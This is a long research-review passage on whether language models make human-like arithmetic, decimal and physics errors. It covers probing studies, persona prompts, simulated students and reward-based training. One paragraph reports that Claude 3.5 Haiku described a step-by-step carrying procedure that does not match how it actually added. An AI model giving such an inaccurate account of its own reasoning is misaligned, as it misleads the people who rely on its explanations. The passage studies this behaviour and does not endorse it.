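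### Columns or whole numbers

For 3 − 8, a model that leaves out the minus sign answers 5, and so does a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The main results for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 use single-digit problems, which cannot distinguish these errors, so they are not evidence that the models share the pupil's misconception. Problems with longer numbers can distinguish them. For 38 − 52, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 26, while leaving out the minus sign gives 14.

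The published scores show that the OLMo models do not use the pupil's rule for subtraction. For two different numbers from 0 to 999, the rule gives an answer of the right size only if subtracting the smaller number from the larger requires no borrowing. There are 55 ways to choose two digits so that the first is no larger than the second, so 55³ = 166,375 pairs of three-digit strings require no borrowing. Removing the 1,000 pairs of equal numbers leaves 165,375, about 33% of the 499,500 possible pairs. A model that used the rule would therefore get the size right on about a third of the problems, but the OLMo models did so on over 95%.

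Llama-3-8B's score of 33.5% is close to the pupil's, but apparently by coincidence, since it rose to 88% after five examples. Llama-3-70B was almost perfect on problems with positive answers, whereas the pupil's rule would fail on two thirds of them. These models calculate the difference between two whole numbers but lose its sign, while the pupil makes mistakes within individual columns.

The missing sign may still have a human counterpart. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues mention various wrong rules that researchers had identified in pupils' work with positive and negative numbers. A rule that drops the sign would be a closer human match than smaller-from-larger. To compare pupils with models, researchers would have to give both the same problems, including some, such as −3 − 5 and −3 + 8, for which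 different sign rules give different answers.

### Is the sign there inside?

Jobanputra and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal activations contained the missing sign. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of those activations, to tell whether an answer should be positive or negative. The probes were right every time for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.7% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that models represent the sign but often fail to write it.

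The probes may have done part of the computation themselves. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) found that linear probes could estimate the logarithms of both numbers in an addition problem from a model's activations, even several tokens later. The larger number has the larger logarithm, so log *a* − log *b* has the same sign as *a* − *b*. If one weighted sum of the activations approximates log *a* and another approximates log *b*, their difference is also a weighted sum, and it is positive when *a* is larger. A linear probe could therefore find the sign even if the model had never compared the numbers.

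In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) faced the same problem with addition, since their probes might have been doing the addition themselves. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, on a set of sums, half of which it got wrong. Probes recovered the first digit of the correct answer over 90% of the time. The digits of the two numbers were already readable in layer 5 of 26, but the correct answer became readable only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded earlier. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the answer that it doesn't fully use.

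A similar comparison across layers would strengthen the claim about the minus sign, because the published probes used only the final layer. Researchers could test the claim even better by amplifying the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the minus sign appears.

### Are negative answers too rare in text?

People usually put the larger number first when they write a subtraction, so most answers in ordinary text begin with a digit. In other contexts, "3-8" is a page range or a match score. This could explain why a model rarely starts its answer with a minus sign, but only if the model has seen too few problems like 3 − 8 and falls back on the more general habit. A perfect imitator would learn what people write after 3 − 8 in particular, which is presumably −5 in most cases, even if such problems are uncommon.

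One could test this by training small models only on correct subtractions and varying how many have negative answers. If models trained on few such problems drop the minus sign, human errors in the training data are not needed to explain the mistake. The experiment should vary the number of negative answers separately from their share, since the cause might be too few negative examples or a large majority of positive ones.

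Changing the wording would be an easier test. Temperatures below zero and overdrawn bank accounts are common in text, so a model that has only learned a habit about bare equations might do better when asked for the temperature after it falls 8 degrees from 3 than when asked for 3 − 8. The result would still leave some doubt about the cause, because language models often solve one formulation of a problem and fail on an equivalent one, as Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) point out in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

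### How models add

A model that reads 226 as a single token does not receive its digits separately, so it probably does not subtract column by column, as pupils do on paper. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four such base models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, do arithmetic. They replaced or switched off parts of each model to see which parts its answers depended on.

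In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron supports answers between 150 and 180 because the result lies in that range. Others respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined support makes it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems where that pattern applied from about 95% to 66% on average. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the correct answers.

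The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched, if anything, more of the neurons' patterns, but the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. This looks quite unlike a bug, where one missing step causes a whole set of wrong answers.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the patterns as waves. The researchers studied GPT-2-XL after training it on sums until it was 99.7% accurate. Some parts of the model favour all numbers of roughly the right size. Others favour all numbers with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, which fixes the last digit. For 15 + 93, the first kind favours numbers around 108, and the second favours 98, 108, 118 and so on.

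Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar arrangement in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model represents a number as a position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Adding two numbers amounts to turning the circles, much as adding three hours turns the hand of a clock. This description overlaps with the bag of heuristics, although it sounds more like an algorithm, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number is responding to one position on the circle that repeats every 10. The evidence for the clock method is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama uses a modified version.

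The circles help explain which mistakes to expect. Suppose the correct sum is *s*, and each circle supports a possible answer *n* according to how closely their positions agree. With equal weight on every circle, which is a simplification, the total support is

*S*(*n*) = Σ cos(2π(*n* − *s*)/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

| Possible answer | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
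| Correct sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Off by 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Off by 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Off by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| Off by 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

An answer that is off by 10 has almost as much support as the correct one, while an answer that is off by 1 has far less. Three of the four circles can't distinguish numbers that are 10 apart, so a little noise in the fourth is enough to cause an error. (The position along the line separates numbers that are 100 apart, which all four circles would confuse.)

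Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced both kinds of error. When they removed the slow waves, which carry the rough size, from one type of layer, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. When they removed the fast waves from the other type of layer, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6.

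In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, also splits addition between separate paths. To add 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum as near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95. The same memorised fact helps the model complete tables and work out the year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced it with the fact for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for one such year changed from 1995 to 1998.

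When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add, so a human-sounding explanation of a wrong answer is poor evidence that it followed a human procedure.

### Forgotten carries and errors of ten

If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. The table compares this error with other ways of getting the sum wrong.

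| Cause | Answer to 36 + 59 | Where the error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil forgets to carry | 85 | Only where a column adds up to ten or more |
| Pupil writes each column's full sum | 815 | Only where a column adds up to ten or more |
| Model's estimate is too low | 85 | With or without a carry |
| Model's estimate is too high | 105 | With or without a carry |
| Model gets the last digit wrong | A number close to 95 | With or without a carry |

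When models get arithmetic wrong, their answers are mostly off by a multiple of 10. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this was true of 93% of errors for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2, two openly available base models. The figure was 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody outside Google and OpenAI can inspect these last three models, so their errors show only that they might work in the same way as the open ones.

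Kantamneni and Tegmark tested directly whether GPT-J's addition errors come from forgetting to carry. The model got 19.5% of the sums of numbers up to 99 wrong. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If the model had been forgetting to carry, the answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from problems whose last digits add up to ten or more, but such problems were not significantly more common among those errors than among the others. The answers that were 10 too high also count against this explanation, since leaving out a carry can only make a sum smaller.

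Kantamneni and Tegmark instead trace the errors to the last stage, where the model turns its internal result into a number. At this stage, the model gives substantial support to numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer. It is also generally biased toward smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common. GPT-J therefore often gives the same answer as a pupil who forgets to carry, but for a different reason. Counting these matches only on sums with a carry would make the error look like a shared misconception.

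The conclusion may not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. These models do treat digits by place. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B's activity for the 6 in 5678 + 1234 with that for a 9, the model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Unlike a pupil who works from the right, such a model also has to write the first digit of a sum before the others, so it must account for carries in advance. For 348 + 256 it must begin with 6, because the carry from the units brings the tens to 10.

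Most of the errors that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B were in the first digit, as we would expect if the model has difficulty looking ahead. But a poor estimate of the sum's size could also produce a wrong first digit. Separating these explanations would require comparing sums that need a carry into the first digit with sums of the same size that don't.

Models also seem to use shortcuts in multiplication. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, report that models first learn the parts of an answer that depend on the fewest digits, then learn more complicated patterns, without learning the procedure for multiplication. A pupil who keeps making the same kind of mistake usually knows most of the procedure but is missing a step. Models seem not to have the procedure at all, so there is little reason to expect them to make the same errors.

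### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In 2024 several leading chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Many pupils make the same mistake. Some think that a decimal with more digits is always larger, and others read the digits after the point as a whole number, so they compare 11 with 9. Both rules give the wrong answer here, but they give different answers for 9.05 and 9.8. A pupil who counts digits chooses 9.05 as the larger, while a pupil who compares 5 with 8 correctly chooses 9.8.

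A model could also learn the error from text that contains no mistake. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Later in 2024, the research group Transluce examined a small Llama model that made the same error with 9.8 and 9.11. Neurons associated with the attacks of 11 September and with Bible verses were active, and suppressing some of them made the model more accurate. This supports the idea that the model had applied the order of dates and verses to decimals, much as ChatGPT had apparently applied textbook problems about circular motion to a rocket. The model may still have learned the error partly from people who get decimals wrong, since suppressing one cause of an answer can change it even if there are others.

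Pairs such as 9.347 and 9.5 would help to separate the explanations. A pupil who follows either rule will choose 9.347 as the larger number. But September has no 347th day and no chapter of the Bible has 347 verses, so a model misled by dates and verses should make fewer errors on such pairs than on 9.11 and 9.9.

Current chatbots usually get the original comparison right, and a model that first writes 9.9 as 9.90 is unlikely to get it wrong. As with the Linda problem, though, a model may have learned the correct answer from text discussing the mistake, so unfamiliar pairs of decimals would be a better test.

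## Asking a model to answer as an expert or a novice

A model that imitates text also learns how answers vary with the kind of writer, so a question in a textbook's style tends to get a textbook's answer. A model might therefore avoid a common misconception when asked to answer as an expert but repeat it when asked to answer as a novice.

### Weighing the possible speakers

A perfect imitator would treat the text before a question as evidence about who is speaking. If *c* is that text, *x* the question and *s* a kind of speaker, the probability of answer *y* is

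*p*(*y*|*x*, *c*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*|*x*, *c*) *p*(*y*|*s*, *x*)

Suppose again that experts, who always answer correctly, write 13% of the text about thrown balls, and that everyone else answers like the invented class. With no clue about the writer, the correct answer and the fading force each get about 39%. If the question follows an opening that is 20 times as common in experts' writing as in other people's, the odds that the writer is an expert rise from 13:87 to 260:87, a probability of 75%, and the correct answer rises to 82%. If the opening is instead 20 times as common in other people's writing, the probability of an expert drops below 1%, and each answer's share is almost exactly what it was in the class.

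A clue in the prompt works only if it separated experts from novices in the training text. "I am an expert in physics" may be a poor clue, because textbook authors hardly ever write it. The context also changes only how much weight each kind of speaker gets, so, like selection among sources, it cannot produce an answer that no speaker gives.

### The persona account of truthfulness

No source is right about everything, so knowing who is reliable about vaccines doesn't directly help with a question about knuckle cracking. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how a model could generalize from one subject to another. Reliable sources may resemble each other, for example in formality or in the facts they agree on. A model could group them into one "truthful persona", infer from a prompt whether that persona is speaking, and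 answer accordingly, even on subjects it has never seen a particular source discuss.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be true before it began writing. The probes did only modestly better than guessing, with a best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of about 65%. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up the style of a question or a false assumption in it.

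They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not help the model answer a question about the climate. People rated the answers, and the table shows the share that were true.

| Further training | 164 other TruthfulQA questions | 83 questions from another set of misconceptions |
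|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (another question set) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain on TruthfulQA, since the last two rows show no gain. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that training brought out something the model already had. But the gain on the second set is only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 10. The model may have just learned to deny things, the shortcut that Namjoo and colleagues tested, which would help less on other sets of questions. The drop after training on false answers, by contrast, clearly carried over to the second set.

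A toy experiment shows where such a persona could come from. The researchers invented arithmetic operators with two possible meanings each and picked one at random to be "true". For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false answer is 1. The researchers then trained a small model to predict equations produced by simulated writers, each identified by a name. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others almost never did. In the other, every writer was reliable on some operators but not on others.

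The test used a new writer who had used the true meanings of three operators and had never used the fourth. The model predicted the true meaning for the fourth operator in the first version, but the false one in the second, because the most similar writer in its training data had used the false meaning. In the first version, probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever was writing, so the model seems to have computed both and then selected one.

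In the experiment, "true" was a random label, so the result explains how a model could distinguish two groups of writers, but not why it would favor the group that is right. The result also depends on reliable writers agreeing about nearly everything. Real experts share some errors with everyone else, like the physics graduate students who misjudged the forces between a car and a truck.

### Expert prompts in newer models

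If a prompt determines whose answers a model imitates, telling the model that it is an expert should make it more accurate, unless it already answers as one. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine openly available models, using 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The prompt helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with an expert chosen to suit each question, such as one in ancient history, and improved significantly on 37% of tasks. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11%.

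Accuracy tended to rise with the speaker's supposed education, but each step up, such as from primary to middle school, added only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the difference between real pupils. Irrelevant details often affected accuracy too. Giving Llama 3.1 70B a favourite colour significantly changed its results on 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse, though this counts only the worst of six colours.

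Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert prompts lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short description of the expert and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, 35/36, but got it wrong when told it was a mathematics expert. The prompts did improve the format and tone of answers. Two models trained on written reasoning got better at reasoning, coding and science problems with any persona, even one with irrelevant expertise, so the gain seems to come from the longer prompt rather than the expertise.

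Asking a model to answer as an expert therefore reduces human errors only slightly and unreliably, at best. Post-training has probably already trained these models to answer as a knowledgeable assistant, so the prompt changes little. Both studies used openly available models, many of them small, and neither tested a leading model of 2026. A strong model has even less to gain on school physics because its answers are already nearly always right.

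### Novices on a mechanics test

Asking a model to answer as a novice is more revealing than asking it to answer as an expert, because the model has to depart from its usual answers. In early 2023, *AI and the FCI* told ChatGPT to answer 23 questions from the Force Concept Inventory as a high-school student who had not studied physics and did not understand Newton's laws. The version based on GPT-3.5 gave the students' most common answer to 11 of them, but seven of those answers were correct. The students' most common answer was wrong on 13 questions, and the model matched it on only four of these, while picking at random among the five options would match two or three times.

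A second measure scored each answer to those 13 questions by how many students had chosen it. Always choosing the students' most popular answer would score 100, and random guessing would score 58, according to the paper. GPT-3.5 scored 63 and GPT-4 scored 36. GPT-4 did worst because it kept giving correct answers and presenting them as intuition, for example that an upward pull must equal a downward one because it "makes sense" for forces to balance. GPT-3.5 often cited Newton's laws by name, although it was supposed to answer as someone who didn't know them. The paper suggests that the training text has many examples of students misapplying Newton's laws but few of people like the one described in the prompt, who reason about forces and say they have never heard of Newton.

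Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4 the whole inventory. Asking it to answer as an engineering student or a tenth-grader had no detectable effect on its score. It averaged 24.3 out of 30 in each role and 24.9 with no role.

Naming a misconception had a large effect. When told to answer like someone who believes in impetus, GPT-4 answered that a ball would keep moving around the circle after its string broke. When told to believe in centrifugal force, it answered that the ball would move outward first. But in both cases it also called the belief a mistake and gave the correct answer, so it was predicting what a believer would say rather than answering as one.

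GPT-4 also exaggerated some roles. When told to believe that the stronger object pushes harder, it failed almost every question, although only a few involve two objects pushing on each other. A real student with that belief would get many of the others right. Since the prompt supplied the misconception, its successes show that it could work out what a belief implies, but not that it knew how many students hold it.

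### Supplying the pupil's skills

By 2026 researchers were giving models much more detailed descriptions of the person to simulate. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared eight model configurations with 536 middle-school pupils on 15 fraction subtractions. They divided the topic into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each simulated pupil had. Since a pupil either has or lacks each skill, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

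Without these descriptions, Gemini 3.0 Flash in thinking mode poorly predicted which questions pupils find hard, with a rank correlation of 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the researchers drew the 32 kinds of pupil at random, and to 0.90 when they drew them in the proportions found among the real pupils. So a capable model can hold back a skill when told exactly which one. However, the study marked answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the simulated pupils made the same mistakes as the real ones. The mix of pupils that produced the 0.90 correlation also came from the researchers' data, not from the model.

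Detailed descriptions don't always work. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on 379 algebra questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, using five descriptions of students' mastery. When the models chose the answers themselves, all three tended to perform at their own level, even when asked to answer as weak students. The two studies differ in their questions, models and prompts, so it is hard to tell why one succeeded.

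*One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) avoids role-play by pairing each student with the model whose real skills are most similar, which matched students better than using one model for everyone. A weak model's errors are real, though their causes may differ from those of any student's errors.

### Simulated pupils in conversation

Trainee teachers need a simulated pupil that keeps its misconception while they try to identify it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a broadly capable model talks fluently as a learner but makes unrealistic errors. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and inconsistent from one reply to the next.

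Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated pupils change their minds for the right reason. Take a pupil who says that 182 − 125 is 63, using the smaller-from-larger rule. Feedback about borrowing should help, while feedback about some other misconception, or simply being told that the answer is wrong, should not. The researchers gave seven models all three kinds of feedback and measured how often each led to the correct answer. Their score is

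*F*(relevant) − ½ [*F*(irrelevant) + *F*(generic)]

where each *F* is the share of replies that switch to the correct answer. A pupil who responded only to relevant feedback would score 1. On arithmetic problems, gpt-oss-120b switched 96, 94 and 93% of the time, for a score of about 0.02. The highest score with a standard prompt was 0.11, from the smallest Llama model. Better problem solvers scored lower, since they corrected the answer whatever the teacher had told them.

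The test was harder for the models because it gave them the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to guess which feedback was relevant. That can't fully explain the result, because in a variant where models first explained the wrong answer, several of the stronger ones described the intended misconception well and then dropped it as soon as they received feedback. The study also didn't test real pupils, some of whom would surely recheck their work on hearing that it was wrong.

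Further training on examples of the desired replies raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic problems considerably, by 0.555, and much of the gain carried over to a different set of questions. But another model had written the examples, so Qwen3-4B learned how an ideal simulated pupil behaves, which may differ from how children behave.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines transcripts of teachers talking to simulated pupils. The model's instructions listed what each pupil knew and got wrong. One pupil, Raphael, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the model gave the correct answer, 295, instead of Raphael's answer, 315. The researchers call this competence leakage and relate it to work by Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) on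 "over-knowledge" in simulated students.

The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in three scenarios. In the subtraction scenario, 66.9% of the violations were knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had, and another 12.4% were awareness that he should not have had, such as recognising his own misconception. The researchers picked only conversations with at least one violation, so the transcripts can't show how often simulated pupils commit violations.

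The researchers recreated known cases to find out what makes the failures recur, and asked five model configurations the teacher's question three times each. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, again contradicted the pupil's profile.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
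| The earlier conversation, as part of the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

These rates are high partly because the model had already failed in every case, so the comparison between rows is more useful. Conversation made failures more likely, perhaps because a teacher's questions lead the model to help. Some of the replayed conversations may also have contained earlier lapses for the model to imitate, which would explain why the rate was lower when it wrote its own replies. The labels are also inexact. When a person checked about 200 of the responses on which at least three of the four AI judges agreed, the person disagreed with the judges on 19%.

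More capable models generally broke the profile less often, whereas Do and colleagues found that better problem solvers were less faithful. The difference is probably due to the instructions. A strong model can follow a list of what Raphael does and doesn't know, but when given only a wrong answer, it tends to correct it. In conversation, GPT-5.5 failed more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

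### Did post-training remove the students?

There are two possible explanations for why chatbots imitate novices so poorly. Base models may learn the whole range of human answers, which post-training then narrows to the assistant's. Or base models may never learn the distribution of students' answers, because students' answer sheets are rare in the training text.

Post-training makes a model's answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from Qwen3-14B before and after instruction training. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned model's into 3.58. Since the groups depend on shared wording, some of the lost variety may have been in phrasing rather than belief. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared models' outputs with target distributions, most of them from people's responses. Instruction-tuned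 models were further from the targets than base models on every task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) applied the changes from tuning to a base model a fraction at a time, and the model's samples moved steadily further from the target. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proposes that tuning mostly steers a model towards a narrow style of answer that the base model could already produce.

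None of these studies used students' wrong answers. The closest comparison that did, by Säuberli and colleagues, favours the second explanation, because their base models resembled students no more than their tuned models did. The temperatures they fitted should also have undone any simple sharpening of the probabilities. But they asked the models for plain answers, and a base model might give a novice's answers only when the context suggests a novice.

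A chatbot might still be able to describe the students' distribution if tuning had merely hidden it, but the models that Worden and colleagues tested showed little knowledge of which errors are common. The amount of training a model needs is another clue. Joshi and colleagues argued that a model that learns a behaviour from few examples probably had it already. By that standard, the evidence from Sonkar and colleagues' algebra experiments is mixed, because Llama learned some of the pupils' errors quickly and others hardly at all.

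It is well established that post-training narrows the variety of a model's answers in general, but there is little sign so far that base models ever had the students' mix of errors. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same half-finished worksheet, in which a pupil has followed one wrong rule. Both would then continue it on problems where that rule predicts an unusual answer. If only the base model kept following the rule, the difference would be due to post-training. To test whether the base model's output also reflects how common the rule is, researchers would need worksheets that give the pupil's age and class but no answers, and real pupils' answers for comparison.

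## Training on answers that can be checked

A prompt can change which writers a model imitates, but it doesn't show the model which of them are right. For some questions, a computer program can check whether an answer is correct. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, run a piece of code, or go through a proof line by line. Developers use the results as a training signal, which most researchers call a verifiable reward. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with these rewards has become the dominant form of post-training for reasoning models.

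### Sample, test, reinforce

Training starts with a model that has already learned to imitate text. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can test, and it writes several solutions, each drawn at random from its own probabilities. The program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer passes and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the passing solutions more probable and the failing ones less so, and moves on to the next problem. Because the model learns from its own successes, nobody has to write solutions for it to copy.

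The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the most common recipe for these adjustments, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each solution with the others in its group. If solution *i* has reward *R*ᵢ and the group has *G* solutions, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives its "advantage" as

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)) / std(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)

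where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a solution more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger number means a stronger push. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a problem. Here the group's own average takes its place.

If a share *s* of the group passes, the mean is *s* and the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)). Each passing solution then has an advantage of √((1 − *s*)/*s*), and each failing one has −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)). For a group of 64:

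| Solutions that pass | Advantage of a passing solution | Advantage of a failing solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |

Suppose that a base model gives the correct answer about the thrown ball 2% of the time, the fading upward force 70% of the time, and other wrong answers 28% of the time. The probability that 64 samples include at least one correct answer is

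1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

If exactly one sample is correct, it gets a strong upward push of 7.94. A correct answer gets a stronger push when it is rare than when it is common. The other 63 samples each get a slight downward push, and about 45 of them give the fading-force answer, so that answer receives most of the downward pushes. The calculation does not depend on how many people believe each answer.

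In the other 27% of groups, no sample is correct, so all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that attempt. But once the correct answer's probability rises to 10%, only about one group in 850 has no correct sample.

Many versions of this training also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)), where *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the model gave answer *y* at the start, *p*(*y*) is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is then

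*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/β)

Group relative training only approximates this result, in which the probability of every answer that passes rises by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to every answer that fails. If the factor is 1,000, the correct answer about the ball rises from 2% to 95%, and the fading-force answer falls from 70% to 3%. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

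A test of the final answer doesn't check the steps that led to it. A model that followed the smaller-from-larger rule in subtraction would earn the full reward on any problem that doesn't require borrowing. Training can remove such a rule only if it includes problems on which the rule fails. People also write the answer keys, and if the writer of a key believed in impetus, the reward would teach impetus. A proof checker avoids this problem because it tests the argument itself instead of comparing the conclusion with someone's answer.

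*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, compares checkable rewards with human ratings. Ratings are noisy, so the hard part is working out what people prefer. Checkable rewards are much less noisy, but a model may almost never receive one, because it first has to find a correct solution, which becomes the main difficulty.

### Rewarding the majority

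Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no test. The model answers the same question many times, and software reports the most common final answer. Like a low temperature, this removes independent errors and keeps shared ones. With the probabilities above, 64 samples contain on average 45 votes for the fading force and 1.3 for the correct answer. The chance that the correct answer gets at least as many votes as the fading force is less than one in a billion billion, and drawing more samples makes it smaller.

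Researchers can also train a model without an answer key by treating the majority answer as correct and rewarding every sample that agrees with it. In the example, however, the 45 samples with the fading force would each have an advantage of +0.65, and the other 19 would each have −1.54. Training would therefore make any correct answer among those 19 less probable. The table compares the two kinds of reward, again assuming that rewarded answers gain a factor of 1,000.

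| | Correct answer | Fading force | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 70% | 28% |
| After rewarding answers that pass the test | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| After rewarding the majority answer | 0.003% | 99.96% | 0.04% |

Training on the majority answer also makes the error harder to correct later. The chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct falls from 73% to about 0.2%, so a checkable reward introduced then would rarely have a correct answer to reinforce.

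If the correct answer had started at 40% and the errors had been scattered, the most common answer would have been right, and rewarding it would have worked as well as using the answer key. Rewarding the most common answer can therefore raise a model's average score while strengthening its misconceptions.

### Does the training add ability?

Reward training can reinforce only what a model already produces at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues asked whether it gives a model any new ability or only makes the model choose its best solutions more often. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

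pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a whole test, researchers average this over the problems. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained directly on checkable rewards, without training on worked solutions in between. On several mathematics tests, the trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models consistently caught up and overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds.

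A hypothetical test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reward training teaches it to favour a method that works on the first problem but never on the second, so its success rates become 95% and 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@*k* | Trained model, average pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
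| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks only once, but it can no longer solve one of the problems the base model could. On this view, reward training concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce, and sometimes eliminates rare correct solutions.

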